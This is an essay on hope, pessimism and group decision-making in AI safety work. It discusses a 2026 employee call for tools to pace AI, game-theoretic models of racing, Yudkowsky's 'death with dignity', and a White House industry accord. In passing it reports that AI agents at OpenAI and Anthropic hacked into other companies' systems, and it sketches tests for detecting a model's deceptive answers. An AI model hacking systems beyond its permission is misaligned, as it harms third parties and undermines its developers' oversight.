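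The staff wanted help building tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of the coverage was less precise. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

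The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists many senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Many of the signatories do not work on safety, and all of them worked for companies building frontier models, so the list does not show what campaigners or independent researchers thought.

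OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement. Gold quotes OpenAI as agreeing that developers might need to pace AI and hoping to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, but neither rejected the statement, and senior staff at both companies signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by supporting it, since neither had to slow its own work.

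Some of the clearest reservations came from people who signed. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

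Their employers also disagreed about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Willison discusses the statement alongside another open letter, which defended these models. Anthropic did not sign that letter and published its own position three days later, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on such models but warning of their misuse. Anyone who tries to design the tools will face this dispute again, because it is harder to pace work on models that people everywhere have already downloaded.

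### A shared demand or a shared hope

The signatories clearly share a demand. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits this to the letter's wording. The drafters asked for preparation without demanding immediate action, wrote of "pacing" and avoided the word "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be, so people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign. (He complains that many opponents ignored these distinctions.) Rawls called this sort of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for reasons from their own outlooks. The letter's demand would pass Howard's test more easily than a call for a halt.

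It is less clear that they share a hope. Their first sentence comes close to the standard account, since they say that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed", and they presumably want that future. But people also sign statements out of fear, prudence or duty. Sawyer may even hope that nobody ever uses the tools he asked for. The hope he could most easily share with the others is that good tools will exist before anyone needs them. This is a small hope, for one step toward a negotiated slowdown, and people can share it whether they want to use the tools tomorrow or never.

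The signatories would meet part of Huber's condition for hoping together, since each can see who else signed, but they cannot tell from a signature whether that person is hopeful. In Lacelle-Webster's terms, they seem more to be hoping alongside one another. They made a request of the government but no promises to one another, not even to press their own company to slow down if its rivals did.

Mowshowitz wrote that the statement "noticeably increases my hope that we will manage to not die". He cited its likely impact and the evidence it provides of wide support. Since he was responding to evidence, he may have meant that he now thought survival was more likely. This is one reader's reaction, and he did not claim that the signatories shared it.

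Schulman's comment on the statement suggests a different benefit. He signed because it helps to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Whether this would help companies to slow down depends on what each of them wants. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. They might instead be in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each would rather slow down as long as the others do too. The difference can come down to one number. Here are some invented payoffs for a company with one rival:

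| Company's choice and rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| Company races, rival slows down | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Company slows down, rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the company's credence that its rival will slow down. In both games, slowing down has an expected payoff of 4*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of

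5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2,

which is always more than 4*p*, because *p* cannot exceed 1. In the assurance game, racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2,

so the company does better to slow down if *p* is greater than 2/3.

A company that gives its rival a 10 percent chance of slowing down can hope for a joint slowdown, but it would not gain by slowing down first in either game. In the assurance game, it would gain only if it were optimistic that its rival would slow down too. Thomas Hobbes set a similar but weaker condition for seeking peace. In a passage that Blöser and colleagues quote, he wrote that everyone ought to seek it "as farre as he has hope of obtaining it".

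If the companies are in an assurance game, the statement could help by raising each company's estimate of the others' willingness, and tools that let them verify one another's conduct could raise it much further. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would be enough without penalties for racing. The comments on the statement fit both descriptions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who thinks individual companies and countries have an interest in accelerating even if humanity does not. That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, although his signature shows that some people inside the companies would prefer a different outcome.

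The signatories will learn how much more they agree on when somebody designs the tools. They will then have to decide who may order a slowdown, on what evidence and for how long, and Sawyer and Amodei might answer differently.

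## Working together without hope

The company employees who signed the July 2026 statement did not need to share a hope to make a joint request. Some people in AI safety think a group can work together for years in the same way. Its members would agree on what to do and do it, and whether any of them felt hopeful would be a private matter. If they are right, pessimists don't need collective hope, and their colleagues don't need to hope on their behalf.

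A person can be pessimistic without giving up, though many people assume that pessimists stop trying. Van Der Lugt, in *Pessimism*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who left out this possibility when he gave his readers two choices. They could be pessimistic, give up and help the worst to happen, or they could be optimistic and perhaps make the world better.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Akash knew many people who thought their projects had little chance of helping and who found it hard to stay motivated. Akash (2023) wrote about them in *Fighting without hope*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 March 2023 and also on LessWrong.

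Akash gave separate names to three things that usually go together. "Epistemic hope" means thinking that a plan is likely to work and to matter. "Emotional hope" means feeling good about the plan, whatever one's forecast. Effort is the time, energy and resources that one puts in. Three invented characters show how they can come apart:

| Character | Chance that the plan works | Feeling about the plan | Effort |
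|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | Good | High |
| Bob | Below 10% | Good, because he is proud of himself and his colleagues | High |
| Carol | Below 10% | Frustrated, disappointed and hopeless | High |

Akash suggests several reasons why Carol might keep trying. She may think fighting is dignified, have something to protect, or see herself as a person who tries. She may also do it from habit, to impress her friends, or because she has nothing better to do.

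Akash wrote all three characters as hard workers, so they are not evidence of how common people like Carol are or how long such people keep working. But Akash claimed to know people like Bob and to feel like Carol at times. Stitzlein could be a fourth character, since after Obama's election she sat on her couch, confident that things would improve, and did nothing to help.

What Akash calls epistemic hope, philosophers would call optimism, and most of them do not think hope has to feel good. Carol can therefore lack both of Akash's kinds of hope and still hope in the standard sense, as long as she thinks her plan has some chance. She lacks hope only on accounts that also require her to view that possibility favourably.

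It is unclear whether Carol despairs. *Despair* (2025) presents despair as a mode of sadness in which a person still wants an outcome but sees its prospect unfavourably. That fits Carol well, but the paper also treats passivity as a key feature of despair, and Carol is working as hard as anyone.

### Death with dignity

Akash quoted the post usually known as "Death with Dignity", which Eliezer Yudkowsky had published on LessWrong on April Fools' Day 2022. With Yudkowsky's approval, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained that the title and the last answer were jokes and the rest was sincere.

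Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to survive advanced AI. He saw that people find it hard to work for a goal they do not expect to reach, since doubling humanity's chance of survival might only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with more dignity, and he measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then in bits

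log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 percent. By this measure, someone who thinks the odds are terrible can achieve as much as someone who thinks they are even. She can also succeed in her own work even if humanity dies.

The measure does not reward resignation, although the word "dignity" suggests it. Yudkowsky imagined a reader asking whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and no longer fighting, and he dismissed the idea because it would do nothing for the odds. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the midwinter gathering Secular Solstice, includes one of his examples of dignity. In that example, humanity would die with more dignity if someone had warned the managers of an AI project, even if they went ahead, than if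 nobody had tried to work out how to produce a warning.

He also wanted to protect people from wishful thinking. He thought they should keep living in the world they believe is real, however bad it looks, rather than one where a favourite plan is sure to work. They could then use a "positive miracle", a surprise showing that their model of the situation was too gloomy.

Readers argued about whether the "0%" was literal. Yudkowsky's colleague thought it obviously was not, while another reader preferred to take Yudkowsky at his word. The colleague's reading fits the mathematics better, because the log odds of a zero probability are minus infinity, and doubling a chance of zero leaves it at zero. Nadia, who gave humanity no chance, could not earn a single bit of dignity. Anyone who can use Yudkowsky's measure therefore has a credence above zero and meets the belief condition for hope.

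One reader noticed a problem with using log odds to choose projects. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent confident that the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her model is wrong and the true figure is 50 percent. Project A would double the odds of survival only if the figure is 0.1 percent, and project B only if it is 50 percent. On average, A adds 0.9 bits of log odds and B adds 0.1. But A raises her overall probability of survival by only about 0.09 percentage points, while B raises it by about 1.7.

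She can avoid the problem by first working out her overall probability, which is about 5 percent, and then taking its log odds. Log odds rise whenever probability does, so B is now better on both measures. She would then make the same choices whether she aimed for dignity or survival. The two aims differ in what she counts as success, and therefore in how she feels about a project that leaves the odds poor.

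### Playing to one's outs

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name. It made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting, and he found it depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind works out which cards could save her and prepares for one of them to turn up. If she has one draw left and 2 of the 40 remaining cards would win, preparing for them gives her a 5 percent chance of winning, while a move that only limits her losses gives her none.

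In AI safety, people have to find the outs before they can play to them. Ladish expects any workable plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. If a plan needs three independent successes, each with a 20 percent chance, the plan has a 0.8 percent chance of working. Someone who raises one of the three to 40 percent doubles the plan's chance to 1.6 percent, which adds about one bit of dignity. Yudkowsky and Ladish could both call that good work.

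Yudkowsky told his readers not to focus their emotions on a goal they would probably not reach. Ladish deliberately focuses his on such a goal, because thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning. He sees no conflict between hoping for success and thinking it unlikely, but he allows that Yudkowsky's phrase may suit other people better.

This is good evidence that a group can work together without sharing a hope, since two people who give each other such different advice could still carry out the same plan. MIRI seems to work this way. Yudkowsky's colleague wrote that MIRI does not tell researchers what probability to assign to doom or how to motivate themselves. In the 2021 survey, five MIRI researchers put the chance of a drastic loss from AI systems acting against their deployers' intentions at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

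A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described a different way to work without hope, by no longer wanting the grim expectation to go away. The writer pointed out that people play hard and enjoy themselves in video games where the enemy always overwhelms them in the end. The writer kept survival as the goal, which Yudkowsky had replaced with one people could reach, and tried to lose the craving and aversion that went with it. The writer managed this for at least a day, credited meditation, and warned that it might be a fluke.

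The writer's considered aim was still to prevent catastrophe, but the longing had gone. Whether the writer still hoped depends on whether the wanting involved in hope requires longing or only an aim. If it requires longing, then someone can work to prevent catastrophe without hope.

The same writer told a story about a strategy game that seemed lost, with nothing left to build except boxes of dirt. The writer kept throwing dirt at the other player out of stubbornness and eventually won. Because the effort only seemed futile, the story gives people a reason to doubt their pessimism, but not a reason to work when that pessimism is correct.

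### Norlock and Tessman on struggle without victory

Two philosophers have defended that harder position. Norlock (2018), in *Perpetual Struggle*, thinks the great evils of history, such as war, persecution and starvation, cannot disappear, whereas Rawls thought they eventually would once people had removed the worst political injustices. By "evils" she means the most serious harms, ones that people could foresee and culpably inflict. She argues that just institutions do not guarantee that individuals will behave well, and that each generation has to learn from scratch what the last one knew. It may fail to learn it, or may use the lesson for something worse.

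Norlock concludes that people should go on resisting evils, helping victims and enjoying their lives, but should stop measuring their work against a final victory. She compares the work to housekeeping, because good housekeepers don't expect to wash the dishes once and for all. People can get better at such work by practising their skills, taking turns, sharing burdens and renewing their promises. To the objection that she is asking people to be happy as Sisyphus, who pushed a stone up a hill forever, she replies that history has no summit for them to fall short of.

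Her account fits one part of AI safety well. A developer that controls one model still has to control the next, so the work may never end. But unlike a housekeeper who falls behind, nobody can catch up after an extinction. If a system for keeping AI safe has a 2 percent chance of failing catastrophically each year, it has only about a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Norlock could still say that each year of safety is worth having for the people who live through it.

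In *Expecting Bad Luck*, Tessman (2009) considers pessimists who know that oppression will keep harming them. She argues that when they resist, even without hope, their resistance expresses the sense that they still have a claim on a flourishing life, although oppression puts that life out of reach. They assert this claim by protesting, whether or not they expect the protest to change anything.

A PauseAI volunteer who expects to fail could reason in the same way. She could think that everyone has a claim to a future and that AI companies have no right to gamble with it, and assert this with others outside a company's office. The argument is less useful to a researcher, because an experiment with no chance of contributing anything does not obviously express a claim to survive. Tessman was also not recommending feeling hopeless, and Norlock reports Tessman's concern that a lasting disposition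 to feel that way can damage oppressed people.

### What could hold such a group together

Duty is the most obvious candidate for what could keep people working together without hope. The pipeline protesters Stockdale discusses took part out of duty, and Norlock says that when her hope is almost gone, she turns to the needs of vulnerable people and damaged places. But people can do their duty separately. Five researchers who each feel obliged to reduce the risk may still have no reason to do it together, unless they have also made the kind of commitments to one another that Gilbert describes.

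Loyalty gives people a reason to keep working together without hope. A commenter on Akash's post claimed that most soldiers fight for their squadmates and for the expectations of family and friends, not for ideals. Akash found it helpful to be around people of integrity and to remember that MIRI had kept trying for more than a decade. A team held together by affection might survive a lot of bad news, but it might also keep going after every idea it was founded on has failed, as soldiers can stay loyal to one another in a pointless battle.

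Pride in the work keeps Bob cheerful. This pride does not depend on the final outcome, and colleagues can give one another good reason for it by recognising careful work. Yudkowsky's dignity is a demanding form of this pride because people earn dignity by improving the odds. A group proud only of its courage or cleverness could stay proud while achieving nothing.

Working from habit takes the least encouragement. A team that meets every Monday to review its results will probably meet next Monday, whatever its members think of the future. But it may also carry on with a plan that has stopped making sense. MIRI has tried to guard against this. It describes its staff as people who care deeply about humanity's future and share "a loose set of intuitions" about the problem, and it wants them to drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. In 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote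 that the research effort it had begun three years earlier had largely failed, but the organisation continued to operate.

Some of these ties can hold between people who disagree about humanity's odds. In Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speaker at the midwinter gathering thought humanity's chances were "actually pretty good" but still found the phrase "death with dignity" clarifying.

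### Smaller hopes

Someone who thinks groups need hope can reply that many of these people still hope, either for something smaller or for survival without expecting it.

Much of the evidence for this reply comes from Norlock. She writes that some hope is inevitable in any creature with a will, and that nobody would walk to a bus stop with no hope of a bus. She rejects the hope that evil will end, which people build up by telling one another stories about moral progress. She replaces it with hope for what psychologists call adjustment goals, such as living well under oppression, rather than change goals, such as ending it. In her example, a housekeeper has no hope of a permanently clean kitchen but can hope to have the dishes done by nine.

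MIRI's recent history supports the same conclusion. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most powerful AI for a very long time. Its leaders had lost most of their hope for a solution to alignment in time, so they made public communication and policy MIRI's new priority.

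Yudkowsky and Soares later published a book for the public in 2025. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction to the danger, gives the book's title as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is bleak but conditional, leaving open the possibility that nobody builds it. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraising after the book, a representative (MIRI, 2025) said MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, which Ladish would probably call looking for outs.

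Other pessimists say outright that they hope. After one AI safety researcher wrote an essay on reasons for hope, a reader asked for a list of the truths left out because they were discouraging. The researcher replied that hope is an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. In the same reply, the researcher called a 95 percent chance of human extinction within their own lifetime credible and awful, and thought it unlikely that tools for understanding the inside of AI models would be good enough by the time researchers needed them. *i have hope*, a LessWrong post, defines hope as thinking that success is possible and worth working to make more likely. Its writer has hope in that sense but does not believe "we will win".

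That definition makes the reply too easy. Carol has hope because she thinks her plan might work and is worth working on, but by that standard almost anyone who tries something difficult has hope. The claim that groups cannot work without hope would then be true by definition, and an organiser would learn nothing from it about how to run a team.

Philosophers and critics also disagree about what "hope" means. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, according to the publisher's description, van der Lugt asks people to strive for change while expecting nothing except the knowledge that they did what morality required. New Humanist's review, *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*, reports that she finds this virtue in Greta Thunberg, who told an audience at Davos, "I don't want your hope." First Things' *Hope Without God?* objects that van der Lugt has misunderstood hope, but agrees with her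 that some pessimists expect to lose and still keep trying.

### What remains in dispute

Both sides can use Stockdale's definition of hope, as described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Hope Under Oppression*. The standard account defines hope as a desire for an outcome and a belief that it is possible. Stockdale adds a favourable view of that possibility and a recognition that one has limited power to bring the outcome about. Neither side needs to claim that groups must be optimistic, since Bob and Carol both work hard at odds below 10 percent.

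Both sides should also accept that people rarely work without wanting a result and believing they might achieve it. A researcher who runs an experiment to find something out wants to find it out and thinks she might. The exceptions are actions that achieve their purpose just by happening, such as a protest meant only to assert a claim. Such actions could make up most of a campaign but not most of a research programme.

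The remaining disagreement is partly about the favourable view. Carol shows that one person might do without it, but she may have colleagues like Bob, whose pride and energy make her own work easier. A team made up entirely of Carols, which Akash did not describe, would be a much better test. Its members would not take a favourable view of either survival or next week's experiment, and only duty, loyalty and habit would keep them working.

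The two sides also disagree about what the small hopes depend on. The members of an AI safety team may all hope for clear results from Friday's experiment without sharing a hope for humanity's survival, just as bakers may all hope that today's bread will rise. Suppose Carol, a team member, learned beyond doubt that catastrophe was coming whatever anyone did. If she then lost interest in the experiment, her hope for it had depended on some chance of survival. If she finished it anyway, because it was good work and her colleagues needed her part, she could do without the larger hope.

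## How shared hope can mislead a group

Unlike a team that works from duty or loyalty, a hopeful team has a hope to protect from bad news. This gives its members reasons to keep quiet, go along with one another, or accept a hope that somebody else has prepared for them. All of this can happen without wishful thinking. Even if every member's private estimate is honest, the group can badly misjudge its chances because people act partly on what they think the others believe.

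### Private, collective and public hope

In *Trading in Public Hope*, Drahos distinguishes private, collective and public hope, and he thinks public hope is the most dangerous. A patient who hopes to get a medicine has a private hope. Patients who campaign for it together may have a collective one. Public hope is hope that political actors invoke for a societal goal, as when a minister says a trade deal will make the country richer.

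Drahos's evidence comes from trade negotiations between the United States and developing countries over intellectual property rights in AIDS medicines. A patent lets its owner stop other firms from making cheap copies of a drug. Someone who hoped for the benefits of free trade could support an agreement without realising that its patent rules might keep the drugs from people who were dying. He argues that politicians can use public hope to tie people emotionally to economic and social programmes they poorly understand. These programmes may then destroy the institutions that people's own hopes depend on. He also warns of "secret hope", which drives policies that the public does not notice until it is too late.

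In *Collective Hope*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Drahos's article appeared, Braithwaite (2004) uses "collective hope" for hope that a group shares "genuinely and critically". Public hope at its worst is "contagious but superficial", because spin doctors supply it and people who expect to benefit accept it without question. Leaders can use it to keep people quiet about an injustice and put off reform. Braithwaite's definition of collective hope is more demanding than Stockdale's, under which marchers swept up in a speech may hope collectively without having examined the hope at all.

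Braithwaite accepts that public and collective hope overlap and can support each other. An article in the issue by Clifford Shearing and Michael Kempa is about the museum on Robben Island, where South Africa's apartheid government imprisoned Nelson Mandela. They ask whether the museum peddles public hope or helps South Africans form a collective one. Since they think all hope is socially constructed, they look at whether people can contest it. The museum employs guides who lived on the island with Mandela. The guides tell their stories without a script, and visitors can disagree with them.

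Courville and Piper reach a similarly mixed conclusion in *Harnessing Hope Through NGO Activism*, based on interviews with campaigners for migrant workers' rights and fairer trade. Powerful groups can hijack hope, but marginalised groups can also use it to find a collective voice. Drahos himself does not want people to give up on public hope. In Braithwaite's summary, he wants them to scrutinise it, compare it with the alternatives, research it, and develop it openly with both sceptics and supporters.

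### The White House accord

Two months after AI company employees asked for tools to slow development in the Pacing the Frontier letter, their employers made a public promise of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, in which each company promises to:

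1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into technical systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the companies' agreement as not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

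Consumer law might help enforce the promises indirectly. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, explains that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. Jung was writing about state laws, months before the accord, but the rule could presumably apply to a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls. It would not require the company to hire an auditor.

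The accord expresses what Drahos defines as a public hope, because political actors use it to invoke a goal for society. The signatories say they want "a positive future for the American people and the world". It is less clear whether this is the superficial kind of hope that Braithwaite warns about. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended. If legislators gained that confidence before any auditor had reported, the accord would be calming their concerns prematurely.

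Past experience gives some support to this worry. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, and the models and their risks have since grown. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

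A promise that costs little to make is also weak evidence that a company will keep it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be serious about safety or not. A serious company would sign the accord 95 percent of the time, and an unserious one 90 percent of the time, since signing is good publicity. After the company signs, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is serious as

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

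The observer has learned almost nothing. She would learn more if the company did something that an unserious company would usually avoid, such as letting a critical auditor publish its findings.

Defenders of the accord can reply that it contains more than an uplifting goal, since people can check whether a company has hired an auditor, and the promises have become more specific since September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

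Not everyone who signed the accord presented the problem as solved. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The text leaves room to turn the steps into law, and in late October Crowell & Moring noted that Congress was considering a bill with many of the same principles. Wheeler and Khan were also free to criticise the accord.

It would be premature to call the accord a deception, but it gives outsiders little to examine critically. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four promises requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. Publishing them would do more to meet Drahos's conditions than holding another signing ceremony.

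A separate government programme comes closer to secret hope. On 9 September, advocacy groups sent Trump ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked him to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI systems. The comparison with Drahos's case is imperfect because the public knew the framework existed. Officials may also have good reasons to keep some tests confidential, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them.

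The director of an AI safety institute can give staff misleading hope, for instance by telling them that a plan is working without showing them the results. Members of the community can also mislead one another without a leader's involvement.

### Hidden and copied credences

People may hide their pessimism because they think everyone else is hopeful. Suppose six researchers each privately give their project a 10 percent chance of working, and all would want to drop it if they knew the others agreed. They sound cheerful at meetings, so each assumes the other five would say about 50 percent. When the director asks for estimates, each says 40 percent to avoid standing out, and the director renews the project for another year.

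Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. None of the six has fooled herself, yet the team makes the same decision that wishful thinkers would. Each false answer also gives the others more reason to hide their doubts next time. The emotional atmosphere that Stockdale thinks collective hope needs could make the problem worse, because a member who voices her doubts may feel she is spoiling it for everyone.

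The contributor's low guess before the 2021 survey and the commenter's unease about giving honest answers hint that this happens in AI safety. But a wrong guess can come from ignorance, and the commenter did answer honestly, so neither case shows that concealment is common.

Copying causes a different error, because people mistake repetition for independent evidence. Suppose three colleagues tell Lena that a new safety method works. She knows that each of them, judging independently, would be right 70 percent of the time, and before hearing them she thought the method equally likely to work or fail. If all three judged it independently, the odds that it works are

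(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93 percent. If only one of them tested it and the other two repeated what he said, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 70 percent.

Now suppose Lena runs her own test, which is also right 70 percent of the time, and it suggests the method fails. If she wrongly treats her colleagues' opinions as independent, she will still think the method has an 84 percent chance of working. The right answer is 50 percent, because there have been only two tests and they disagree. If she tells the next colleague that she thinks the method works, he will hear four people agreeing and may ignore his own doubts too. Economists call this an information cascade.

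A newcomer who adopts an experienced forecaster's estimate may well become more accurate, but she misleads the group if she states it as her own and other people count it twice. Even an accurate shared forecast can lead a community to make poor decisions if everyone acts on it in the same way. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of funders who all expect very capable AI within ten years. If each pays only for the projects that look best on that forecast, nobody funds work that would help if AI took thirty years.

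### How gloom spreads

A hopeless group can make the same errors. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may keep that to herself on a forum where pessimism is seen as serious. Newcomers may copy a famous pessimist's P(doom), and others may then treat their agreement as confirmation. Braithwaite observes that fear is as contagious as hope and can quickly make a group lose momentum.

Forum members have argued about whether open despair is part of this problem. After MIRI shifted its attention to public communication, a critic asked why its staff thought expressing despair would help, when most organisations try to keep morale high. The critic expected them to say that despair fits the facts, but argued that emotions do not correspond to facts so neatly. The critic also suspected that some people expressed despair to show their allegiance, since a "Team Optimism" had formed in opposition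 to "Team Despair".

Another member thought the critic had the order of events backwards. In this member's account, optimists kept failing to take in the arguments for danger, so some people decided to be extremely blunt, and the two camps hardened only afterwards.

Both could be right, because giving an estimate is different from expressing a mood. A researcher who says she puts catastrophe at 95 percent gives her colleagues information and makes it easier for other pessimists to speak. If she also says that nothing is worth trying, she may discourage them without telling them anything more about the risk. Neither side offered evidence about how despair had affected anyone's work. But the leaders surveyed in February 2026 still disagreed widely, so gloom has not led everyone to the same view.

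In 2025, a LessWrong contributor made a broader complaint about gloom. The writer suspected that some people had suffered emotional pain before they could talk and now expressed it as fear for the world. When such people met, they would confirm one another's fears, and the danger would seem to grow even without new evidence. The writer also thought that years of alarm had worn people out, because alarm helps people escape an immediate danger but exhausts them when the danger unfolds over decades.

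The writer proposed that if the situation in 2028 still felt much as it had in 2025, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. It could then put more effort into describing a future worth wanting. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level.

Many readers thought the date was too early. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. The writer had not known this and had mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Other readers blamed the publicity around *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The writer had clearly misjudged what the community believed. This could happen without anyone hiding their estimates, because the most alarming forecast had received the most attention.

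The date matters because how much people should learn from reaching 2028 without a catastrophe depends on how likely their theories made one by then. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident in a theory on which AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and 40 percent confident that it never will. If the theory implies only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe before 2028, reaching that year safely should lower her confidence in it from 60 to about 59 percent. If it implies a 50 percent chance, her confidence should fall to about 43 percent.

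Readers also objected to the explanation based on infancy. Even if it were true of some people, it would not show that AI was safe, since a frightened person can be right about the danger. The writer accepted that the concern about AI might be real and that the psychological theory might be wrong. One reader suggested testing part of the theory by giving people a standard mood questionnaire to see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk.

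The proposal's main weakness is that the writer never defined what would count as the situation feeling the same, and asked readers to help define it. This became harder to judge in 2026 when, as Hindustan Times notes, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. A pessimist could see those incidents as the danger arriving, while someone who shares the writer's suspicion could see another round of rising alarm. They could reach 2028 without agreeing on whether the condition for pausing had been met.

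### Safeguards and their costs

An anonymous poll before discussion would help with both hidden and copied credences. If the six researchers had written down their estimates before anyone spoke, the director would have seen six answers of 10 percent. Lena's colleagues could have marked on theirs whether they had tested the method themselves.

Anonymous polls work less well in small teams, where people can often guess who gave which answer. Anonymity also makes it harder to ask a colleague for her reasons or to give more weight to someone with a good record. People may still decline to take part. In the February 2026 survey, for example, leaders with the most awkward estimates may have refused to let the organisers publish them.

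Groups could also hold separate meetings for forecasting and for encouragement, so that nobody has to choose between giving an honest estimate and supporting a tired colleague. In a related forum discussion, one member described trying to be cheerful while keeping beliefs accurate, and complained that people often treat the value of being cheerful as a reason to believe doom is unlikely.

Braithwaite concludes from the articles in her issue that organisers should not offer people the emotional experience of hope without the reasoned analysis. If the encouraging meetings are too separate from the forecasting, members who come only to the encouraging ones will get hope without the analysis. The same people should therefore attend both, preferably with the forecasting first. This takes more time, and someone who leaves the first meeting discouraged may need support before the second.

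A group can protect itself from clinging to a failed plan by agreeing in advance on when to drop it. This would also address Pettit's worry, as Braithwaite describes it, that people who reconsider a plan every time new evidence appears can exhaust themselves and may end up doing nothing. With a fixed test, a team can get on with its work in the meantime without ignoring bad news indefinitely.

A good condition is one that people can observe. A team might hide 20 deceptive answers among a model's outputs and agree to drop its detection method if the method misses more than three. The team will sometimes make the wrong decision. If each answer is an independent trial, a good method that misses 10 percent of deceptive answers in the long run will still fail about 13 percent of the time, and a poor one that misses 30 percent will pass about 11 percent of the time. A larger test would reduce both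 errors but take more work.

Members may also be tempted to reinterpret the condition when the result disappoints them, or to hide a failure because they fear blame. Braithwaite thinks institutions should let people redirect their hopes without blaming one another. A director could promise at the start that dropping the plan would not harm anyone's career, but she would have to keep that promise.

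Anna Salamon's essay *Believing In* offers a way to encourage a project without exaggerating its chances. She distinguishes predicting that a project will succeed from investing in it. A researcher who says "I believe in this" may mean that she will spend a year on the project, even if she thinks it will probably fail. That can be sensible, because a project with a 10 percent chance of success is a better bet than one with a 90 percent chance if its success would do more than nine times as much good.

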